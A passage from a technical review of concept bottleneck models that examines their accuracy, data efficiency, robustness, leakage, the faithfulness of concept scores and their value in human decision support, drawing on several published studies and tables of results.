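where φ is the angle between the image and the axis of the cone, ω is the half-width of the cone, and η sets how strict the test is. An image outside the cone by more than η allows gets a score of zero, so most scores are zero. Nothing here requires training except the sparse linear head.

The table shows accuracy when classes can use an average of 5, 20 or 100 concepts each, and the best accuracy without this limit. The ordinary scores are cosine similarities computed from the same features.

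| Dataset and scores | 5 | 20 | 100 | No limit | Linear classifier on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, hyperbolic | 44.3% | 60.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 25.6% | 56.3% | 62.6% | 69.5% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet, hyperbolic | 17.9% | 44.2% | 56.8% | 58.1% | 65.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 10.2% | 26.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% | 65.4% |

Replacing the features with hyperbolic concept scores lowers ImageNet accuracy by 7.3 points, and limiting the head to five concepts per class lowers it by another 40. The choice of scores hardly affects accuracy without a limit (58.1% against 57.9%), but changes it by 18 points with a limit of 20 concepts. Comparisons between bottleneck models therefore mean little unless the heads are equally sparse.

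Constraining the head more tightly can also improve accuracy. In the robot experiment, *Measuring What Matters* required the weight on "has knees" to be zero or positive. The true weight is negative, so the best permitted value was zero, which removed the concept from the prediction. Accuracy before corrections improved because the model no longer relied on a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting all the concepts then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint, and the unconstrained model ended up more accurate. The head that works best with unreliable concept predictions may therefore be the wrong choice for someone who intends to correct them.

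*Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the bottleneck model's head with a frozen language model that infers the label from the predicted concepts. This model was more accurate than its baselines on the bird and animal datasets. On images of blood cells, ordinary bottleneck models were highly accurate, but correcting their concepts had little effect, which *Chat-CBM* attributes to severe leakage. The language model was more accurate on these images than bottlenecks with yes-or-no concepts, and correcting its concepts improved its predictions.

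A language model is more flexible than a linear head, but it has also learned a good deal about birds and blood cells from its own training. Both contribute to its advantage, and the comparison can't separate them, so it doesn't show how much linear heads had limited those models.

### Language models with concept layers

The same questions arise when a language model has a concept layer. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several such designs for classifying text. Many use an explicit list of concepts, often proposed by a language model, or a single concept stage near the output. The paper compares its own method with earlier ones on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic.

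Sorting articles into four topics is an easy test of a bottleneck. By the rank condition given earlier, three concept scores are enough to allow every linear classifier. A model that writes text has to choose among tens of thousands of possible next words, so good results on topics are weak evidence that a bottleneck would be harmless there. Steerling-8B, the largest model discussed so far, keeps a side channel for this task. A smaller version lost accuracy when Madsen and colleagues removed part of its side channel, but that version had learned to use the channel, so the loss doesn't show how accurate a model trained without one from the start would be.

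*Measuring What Matters* points out that some language-model software is in effect a concept bottleneck. A developer writes fixed questions about an input, the model picks an answer to each, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. If the rule receives only the chosen answers, it has the same limits as a head with yes-or-no concepts.

### Few training examples

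The best-known evidence that bottlenecks need less data comes from the knee X-rays. Koh and colleagues found that a sequential bottleneck model trained on about 25% of the data performed about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. On the bird task, the joint bottleneck did only slightly better than the standard network when data were scarce, and the independent and sequential bottlenecks were less accurate at every dataset size.

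The X-ray experiment measured the amount of data in images, but each image came with ten concept labels and a grade, so a quarter of the images carried 2.75 times as many labels as the full set of grades. The concepts are also unusually informative because radiologists use them directly when they assign the grade. Koh and colleagues compared the bottleneck with the standard network but not with the multitask network, so we can't tell how much of the saving in images requires the bottleneck.

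They also give a formula for a simple case, in which the concepts are linear functions of the input, the answer is a linear function of the concepts, and both have random noise. With many training examples, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of ordinary linear regression, is at most

((K/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here d is the number of inputs, σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the answers and σ_C² is the variance of the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 500 inputs and σ_C² a tenth of σ_Y², the ratio is at most 0.11. If the two variances are equal, the limit rises to 0.51. Concepts save the most data when they are few and radiologists can judge them more consistently than the grade. The formula assumes that the restriction excludes nothing useful, and the ordinary regression again has no concept labels.

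*Measuring What Matters* reports a much larger advantage on a task with 1,000 images of completed Sudoku boards, half of them valid. Each of the 27 concepts represents whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit exactly once, and a board is valid if all 27 are true. The models could decline to answer, but had to be right 99% of the time when they did. Under this requirement, the standard network could classify 2.6% of the boards, while the ordinary bottleneck model could classify 79.8%.

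The paper suggests that the bottleneck helps by splitting the task into detecting each violation and combining the results. But the concept labels also identify which row or column is at fault, while the standard network was trained only on whether the whole board was valid. Testing a multitask network would show whether this extra information is enough without the bottleneck. The result is good evidence that concept labels help on tasks with many separate conditions, but weaker evidence that the bottleneck itself helps.

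The Sudoku task also shows how small concept errors add up. If each of the 27 detectors is independently wrong 1% of the time, 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept; at 3%, 56% do. Lowering the image resolution made the detectors only a few points less accurate, but it raised the share of boards with an error from a quarter to more than half, and the bottleneck model could answer for only 58.8% of the boards.

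Uyterlinde and colleagues tested their hyperbolic method with 1% and 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, using 20 concepts per class. With 1% of the images, accuracy was 43.4%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary concept scores. With 10%, it was 54.7%, compared with 45.9%. Concept scores that reflect a hierarchy therefore seem to help when data are scarce. But both models have a bottleneck, so the comparison doesn't show whether a bottleneck model needs less data than an unrestricted one.

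### Changed backgrounds and noisy images

A model can do well on familiar images by using cues that fail elsewhere. Koh and colleagues tested this by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared against its own kind of background, such as a forest path. In testing, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species.

The standard network got 62.7% of the species wrong, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appears against many backgrounds in training and is less closely tied to any one of them. They warn that this advantage depends on the concepts and the kind of change, and that an arbitrary list of concepts may not help.

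The concept predictions also became less reliable. About 7% were wrong, or eight per bird, roughly double the rate in the ordinary experiment. The comparison again lacks a multitask network, which matters because learning the concepts might make a network's features less dependent on the background even if the final prediction could use all of those features.

Models with side channels may lose some of this robustness, because the head can use the background directly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied a related problem with noise that turns random pixels black or white. With noise in 5% of the pixels, the accuracy of a concept embedding model with a quarter of the bird concepts fell from 74.4% to 24.1%, and its concept predictions became much less certain.

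A person could still recognise many of the concepts in these noisy images and correct the model's predictions of them. In an ordinary bottleneck, each correction replaces a score with a fixed value, so the noise has no effect once every concept is corrected. In a concept embedding model, the vectors still depend on the noisy image after a correction, and accuracy remained well below the level for clean images even after a person had corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

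Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each concept's vector from a fixed part g and a part r(x) that depends on the image:

g + (1 − H(p)) r(x)

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the concept is present, given its predicted probability p. The image-dependent part disappears at p = 0.5, where H is 1, and about half of it remains at p = 0.9. MixCEM also learns to predict the answer from the fixed parts alone, so it can still work when the side channel is weak.

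On clean images, MixCEM's accuracy was within roughly two points of the concept embedding model's. With 5% noise and no corrections, its accuracy collapsed to 29.7%, though this was still better than 24.1%. The benefit was larger with corrections, when its accuracy on noisy images was up to about 48% higher than the concept embedding model's. The method relies on uncertainty as a warning sign, so a concept that the model gets wrong with high confidence would leave the side channel open.

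Uyterlinde and colleagues directly tested whether concepts stay the same under 15 kinds of image corruption. For each image, they divided the number of concepts active in both the clean and the corrupted version by the number active in either. Ordinary concepts scored as low as 0.3 on noisy images. At that score, if each version has 20 active concepts, only about nine are shared. Hyperbolic concepts scored about 0.3 higher on average, and the hyperbolic model was more accurate for 13 of the 15 corruptions.

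The test may have favoured the hyperbolic method, because Uyterlinde and colleagues discarded information from the ordinary scores by cutting them off at a threshold to make them as sparse as the hyperbolic ones. Stability also doesn't show that a model is correct, since it can make the same mistake on both versions of an image.

### Medical images from different groups

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, ran one of the few tests under changed conditions that control for concept supervision. They built ten two-class tasks from chest X-rays and skin images. In training, each class came from a different group of patients or a different source. For example, one disease might appear only in men and the other only in women. In testing, they swapped the groups, so a model that had learned to recognise sex instead of disease would usually be wrong.

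The KnoBo bottleneck uses 150 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 generated from medical research articles, such as whether an X-ray shows lung opacity. For each concept, a language model labelled images based on 2,000 accompanying reports, and these labels were used to train a linear detector on frozen features. The head is also linear, and its loss favours weights whose signs agree with medical knowledge supplied by a language model.

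Yang and colleagues fine-tune the control model's image encoder on the same concept data. A linear classifier then uses all the encoder's features, with no bottleneck. The table gives average accuracy over five tasks of each kind.

| Model | X-rays, same groups | X-rays, swapped | Skin, same groups | Skin, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 95.6% | 47.6% |
| Linear classifier | 95.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
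| Concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 88.9% | 59.1% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 71.9% |
| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 89.9% | 51.4% |
| Bottleneck with side channel | 95.2% | 30.6% | 92.2% | 52.0% |

The paper's own summary gives 70.5% for KnoBo on the swapped skin images, but its five results average 71.9%.

On the swapped X-rays, KnoBo beat the linear classifier by 28 points, and the control model, which has no bottleneck, beat it by 24. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from the concept data. On the skin images, KnoBo beat the linear classifier by 20 points and the control beat it by only 7. About three quarters of the difference between KnoBo and the control came from one task, in which the benign and malignant images were from hospitals in different cities. KnoBo scored 77.5% on that task and the control scored 27.9%. On the other four skin tasks, KnoBo led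 the control by an average of 3.6 points, about the same as on the X-rays.

The restriction is most likely to have helped on the hospital task. Images from two hospitals may differ in lighting or equipment, and 150 scores for medical findings may contain much less information about these differences than the full features do. But the control is imperfect, because fine-tuning on the concept data seems to have damaged the encoder. On ordinary X-ray datasets with random splits, the control scored 67.0%, compared with 73.8% for the linear classifier and 73.1% for KnoBo.

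A bottleneck gave little protection by itself. LaBo also predicts from concepts, but it chooses them using the biased training images and scores them with CLIP. It did about as well on the swapped groups as the linear classifier. Replacing KnoBo's trained detectors with CLIP similarities lowered its average from 73.7% to 69.9% over all the X-ray tests and from 78.2% to 73.4% over all the skin tests. Removing the preferred signs of the weights lowered the averages less, to 71.7% and 78.1%. The model with a side channel used KnoBo's list of concepts and behaved almost exactly like the linear classifier, though it also scored the concepts with CLIP.

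Although KnoBo was more robust, it was less accurate on ordinary skin datasets, scoring 78.1%, compared with 82.8% for the linear classifier and 84.3% for the fine-tuned network. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the concept detectors, which were trained on captions written by an AI model because no large collection of skin images with doctors' reports was available.

The concept scores still carried the misleading cues. Guessing would give 50% on these tasks, but KnoBo scored 38.8% when the groups differed in age and 45.3% when they differed in whether patients stood or lay down. To do worse than guessing, it must have been using age or position, which could reach the head only through the concept scores. The detectors may have learned to respond to age itself, or some of the findings may really be more common in older patients. A doctor would struggle to distinguish these explanations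 by checking the scores against the image. Two medical students rated a sample of 30 X-ray concepts 3.70 out of 4 for relevance to diagnosis, but only 2.77 for how well one could verify them from the image.

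## What does the restriction guarantee about explanations?

A bottleneck can't stop its concept scores from reflecting unnamed properties, such as the ages of KnoBo's patients. What it does guarantee is that two inputs x and x′ with identical concept scores get the same prediction:

if g(x) = g(x′), then f(g(x)) = f(g(x′))

This follows from Koh and colleagues' definition of the model as f(g(x)). It holds for any weights, even if training went badly, and for images unlike any in the training data.

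A side channel removes the guarantee. Saralajew and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify birds using only the concept scores that a model displays. The classifier trained on a concept embedding model's scores reached 52.2% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for the model itself. For an ordinary bottleneck model, the classifier reached 57.2% and the model 58.2%. Much of the concept embedding model's accuracy therefore seems to come from information that a user can't see.

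A linear head also lets a user follow the arithmetic. If s_k is the score of concept k, the logit of class i exceeds the logit of class j by

Σ_k (A_ik − A_jk) s_k

plus a constant if the head has one. Suppose there are two species, the weight differences are 2 for "yellow bill" and −1 for "striped wings", and the scores are 0.9 and 0.3. The bill contributes 1.8 and the wings −0.3, and the total of 1.5 gives the first species a probability of 82%. These contributions are exact, and a user can calculate just as exactly what the model would predict from different scores.

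Two photographs almost never have identical real-valued scores, so in practice the guarantee also needs a limit on the head's weights. If no score differs by more than δ between two photographs, the logit difference changes by at most

δ × Σ_k |A_ik − A_jk|

When the weight differences add up to 3 and δ is 0.01, the change is at most 0.03, which rarely matters. When they add up to 1,000, the change can be as large as 10, which is enough to move a probability from below 1% to above 99%. A screen that rounds scores to two decimal places could then show the same explanation for opposite predictions.

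None of this implies that a short list of concepts is enough to explain a decision. It also doesn't imply that a concept score measures the property it is named after, that the score is based on the relevant part of the image, or that people make better decisions when they use it.

A short list of the largest contributions can be misleading because the small ones it omits can together outweigh them. If the five largest contributions favour a species by 4 in total, and 95 small ones average −0.05, the small ones add up to −4.75 and reverse the decision. The pruning test by Srivastava and colleagues showed that this happens in real models.

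### Scores and their names

Even a complete list of contributions may be a poor guide to which properties matter. Margeloiu and colleagues estimated how important each concept was to their bird models' predictions, then compared these estimates with each concept's importance in a head that receives the true concept values. Importance in that head accounted for 47% of the variation in importance in a sequential model, but only 24% in a joint model. A user of the joint model would see which scores it relied on, but would learn little about which properties distinguish the species.

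Many bottlenecks are fitted to an already trained network, and the images of interest often have no concept labels. One solution is to learn the concept layer from a separate set of labelled images. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with the synthetic objects described earlier. For example, they trained a detector for "striped" on abstract patterns and then applied it to pictures of single objects.

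The detectors were 98% accurate on the patterns and 77% accurate on the objects. The trained head still classified every object correctly, but applying the correct rule from concepts to classes to the same detector scores gave the right class only 21% of the time. When the detectors had learned from the same kind of pictures as the test images, the trained head and the correct rule were both right every time.

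Concept accuracy alone isn't enough to detect the problem. With another collection, concept accuracy was only 70%, yet the correct rule reached 99%, probably because the scores were in the right order but on the wrong side of the yes-or-no threshold.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the new images. They train a classifier to tell the two collections apart from the network's features, and turn its error rate ε into a distance:

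2(1 − 2ε)

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no mistakes. Across the four collections, the correlation between this distance and the loss in concept accuracy was above 0.9. The theory behind the distance also requires that one detector could work well on both collections. This is assumed to hold because the concept has the same meaning in both, but one linear detector may be unable to handle both stripes on objects and stripes in patterns.

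### The part of the image behind a score

A model can score a concept correctly for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. In their examples, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened even with independent training, the scheme they otherwise favoured. However, they showed maps for only a few photographs and suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

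Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of this in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the peak of each concept's map and checked whether it contained the body part that the concept describes. For ordinary bottleneck models built on eight different networks, the box contained the part in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases. If the images had the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, a randomly placed box would contain a given point about 16% of the time, so the lowest scores are no better than chance.

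The paper also introduces a model that computes concepts from the best-matching regions of an image instead of averaging over the whole image. Its scores ranged from 42.4% to 70.5%, and it identified more species correctly than the ordinary bottleneck on all eight networks. The scores aren't quite comparable, because the new model produces its own maps while the others need a separate saliency method. But blanking out the relevant body part considerably lowered the new model's concept accuracy, which supports the result without relying on saliency.

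Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, used masking throughout, covering either the region a concept describes or the region of an unrelated concept. They measured the average change in the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1. In COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the concepts are objects such as bowls.

| Images and model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
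|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| COCO, ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Synthetic shapes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |

In the bird images, covering the tail changed the tail-colour score barely more than covering something else did. The result was much better for the synthetic shapes, where the shape at one location gives no information about the shape at another, so the model can't use another region in place of the right one.

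Even there, Raman and colleagues could push a concept score from one extreme to the other by changing only irrelevant pixels. They searched for the most damaging change without limiting its size, so the result is stronger evidence about deliberate attacks than about ordinary photographs.

The labels seem to be a large part of the problem. Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each concept score comes from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch, so they could locate its evidence without a saliency method. With majority-vote labels, the patch was close to the correct part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. Under majority-vote labels, the species determines every concept, and a bird's head is a good clue to its species, so a model can use the head to predict body concepts.

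*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence that ordinary bottlenecks can avoid this. The study trained models on images of three playing cards, with one concept per card. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive saliency for most concepts fell on the right card, compared with a third if it were spread evenly. When each class always had the same three cards, this share was much lower for most concepts. For instance, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the labels gave the model no way to tell them apart. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference.

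The results were worse for chest X-rays, where less than 40% of the saliency fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined, even for the best concept. This may be partly because the training labels were extracted automatically from medical reports.

A model can reasonably predict the colour of a bird's hidden legs from the rest of the bird. But using that prediction to explain why the model chose a species is circular, because the model has already recognised the species and inferred the leg colour from it.

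### Concept frustration

Correct scores can also confuse a user if the concept list lacks a concept that explains how the others relate. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean shortens both. A model that locates the traveller correctly may therefore report two distances that look contradictory because depth is missing from the concept list.

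In the formal definition, a pair of concepts has a positive sign if they tend to rise together and a negative sign if one tends to fall as the other rises. Two known concepts and a hidden one are frustrated if the product of their three signs is negative. For the traveller, all three signs are negative.

Parisini and colleagues derive the best possible accuracy from the known concepts when all the relationships are linear and the variables follow bell curves:

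1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S/N)

S is the strength of the part of the task that the known concepts capture, and N is the strength of the rest, including noise. The best accuracy is 75% if S equals N and 66.7% if S is a third of N. Frustration doesn't always lower S, but it can when the hidden concept pushes the label one way and the known concepts that vary with it push the other way. In the formula, reversing the hidden concept's effect on the label turns the loss into a gain, even though the correlations among the concepts stay the same.

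In 600 synthetic datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate and predicted their concepts less well when a hidden concept opposed the known ones than when it reinforced them. An unrestricted network did about equally well in both cases. This is good evidence that a missing concept can distort the scores for the others.

Their method for detecting frustration is less convincing. It finds hidden concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits features into many unnamed directions, then compares their effects on an unrestricted classifier with those of the named concepts. If that classifier responds along only one direction in feature space, each concept either raises or lowers its output, and the product of the three signs is always positive. An ideal classifier for the synthetic data would respond this way, so the frustration measured there must come from imperfections in the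 trained classifier.

The method was also tested on sarcastic headlines and on photographs of gulls and terns, with one set of three concepts for each. In both cases, adding the third concept to the bottleneck reduced the measured conflict between the other two, with a p-value of 0.0488. Each test compared ten training runs with overlapping data, so the evidence is weak.

### Corrections as a test of meaning

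Interventions test more directly whether the head uses a score as its name suggests. If it does, replacing predicted values with true ones should improve predictions on average. The label-free robot model described earlier failed this test, since correcting every concept made it much less accurate.

A single harmful correction proves much less. Suppose the head follows the best rule for the invented birds, "species A if both properties are present". A bird of species B has striped wings but no yellow bill, and the encoder gets both concepts wrong. The head receives "yellow bill, plain wings" and correctly answers B. If a person corrects only the wings, the head receives "yellow bill, striped wings" and wrongly answers A. Correcting the bill as well restores the right answer. The first correction did harm because the encoder's two errors had cancelled out, not because anything was wrong with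 the head or the meaning of the concepts.

Other causes are more serious. The head may have learned to use leaked information that the correction erases, or a side channel may already have compensated for the error.

The concept labels can also conflict with what a person sees. Saralajew and colleagues argue that if the score for "curved beak" tracks the species rather than the beak, the head learns to use it as evidence of the species. Someone who corrects the score by looking at the beak then gives the head a value with a different meaning. They didn't test corrections, but the majority-vote labels disagree with the annotations of individual photographs on about 20 of the 112 concepts per bird. A user who reports only what is visible could therefore enter many values that the head never received for that species in training.

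The same labels can make interventions look more effective in experiments than they are. Each species has its own list of 112 values, so an experimenter who corrects the concepts from that list in effect tells the model the species.

Passing the test doesn't show that the detectors work as intended either. Once a person has replaced every score, the encoder no longer affects the prediction, so the result is the same whether the encoder computed "leg colour" from the legs or the head. Schmalwasser and colleagues' test complements this one by keeping the predicted scores and replacing the model's prediction head with the correct rule.

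### Decisions with a bottleneck's help

Few experiments have tested whether people make better decisions with a concept bottleneck. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the largest, recruiting 705 people online for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

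Bogani and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support. The models had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

People were two to four points more accurate when they saw the concepts along with the label than when they saw the label alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%, so people using the model were only slightly more accurate than the model alone.

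Seeing the concepts helped most clearly on emails that the model got wrong. Participants who saw the concepts classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047).

Participants who could change concept values were more likely to change a wrong value than a right one. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. With the emails, where the concepts were more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. But most values are right to begin with, so bad changes can outnumber good ones. If one of six concepts is wrong, these rates imply an average of 0.33 good changes and 0.25 bad ones per sparrow, and 0.22 good changes and 0.45 bad ones per email. This may be why participants were more accurate on sparrows when they changed concepts (88%) than when they changed nothing (79%), but not on emails (82% and 83%).

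About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). But people who choose to change concepts may also be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference for the emails. However, care might matter more on an unfamiliar visual task.

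The conditions in the sparrow study also favoured the bottleneck. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the annotations by hand. A user of the 112-concept bird models would have far more concepts to check, and some would not be visible in the photograph.

### The value of an imperfect intermediate step

Defenders of concept bottlenecks can accept most of these findings and still argue that an intermediate step is useful if people can check and correct it. An ordinary network has no comparable step. Margeloiu and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that correcting concepts can still show which ones matter, provided the model predicts them correctly. Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be harmless when the concept list is incomplete, but they want researchers to identify the source of the extra accuracy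 before crediting the concepts for it.

The reply is convincing when users can judge the concepts for themselves and the head responds sensibly to corrections. The sparrow study comes close to meeting both conditions, and its participants found many of the model's mistakes. The reply is much weaker for concepts that users can't verify, such as many of KnoBo's X-ray findings, because users then have to trust the concept score as they would have trusted the label.

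Many of the faults also look fixable. Furby and colleagues improved the detectors by changing only the data, and Huang and colleagues did so by changing the architecture, without losing accuracy.

But a correct concept value may not come from the relevant part of the image. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part behind a concept, the concept embedding model's score fell by an average of only 0.034, compared with 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A developer can run this test before release, but a user who sees a correct value for "leg colour" can't tell whether the legs influenced it.
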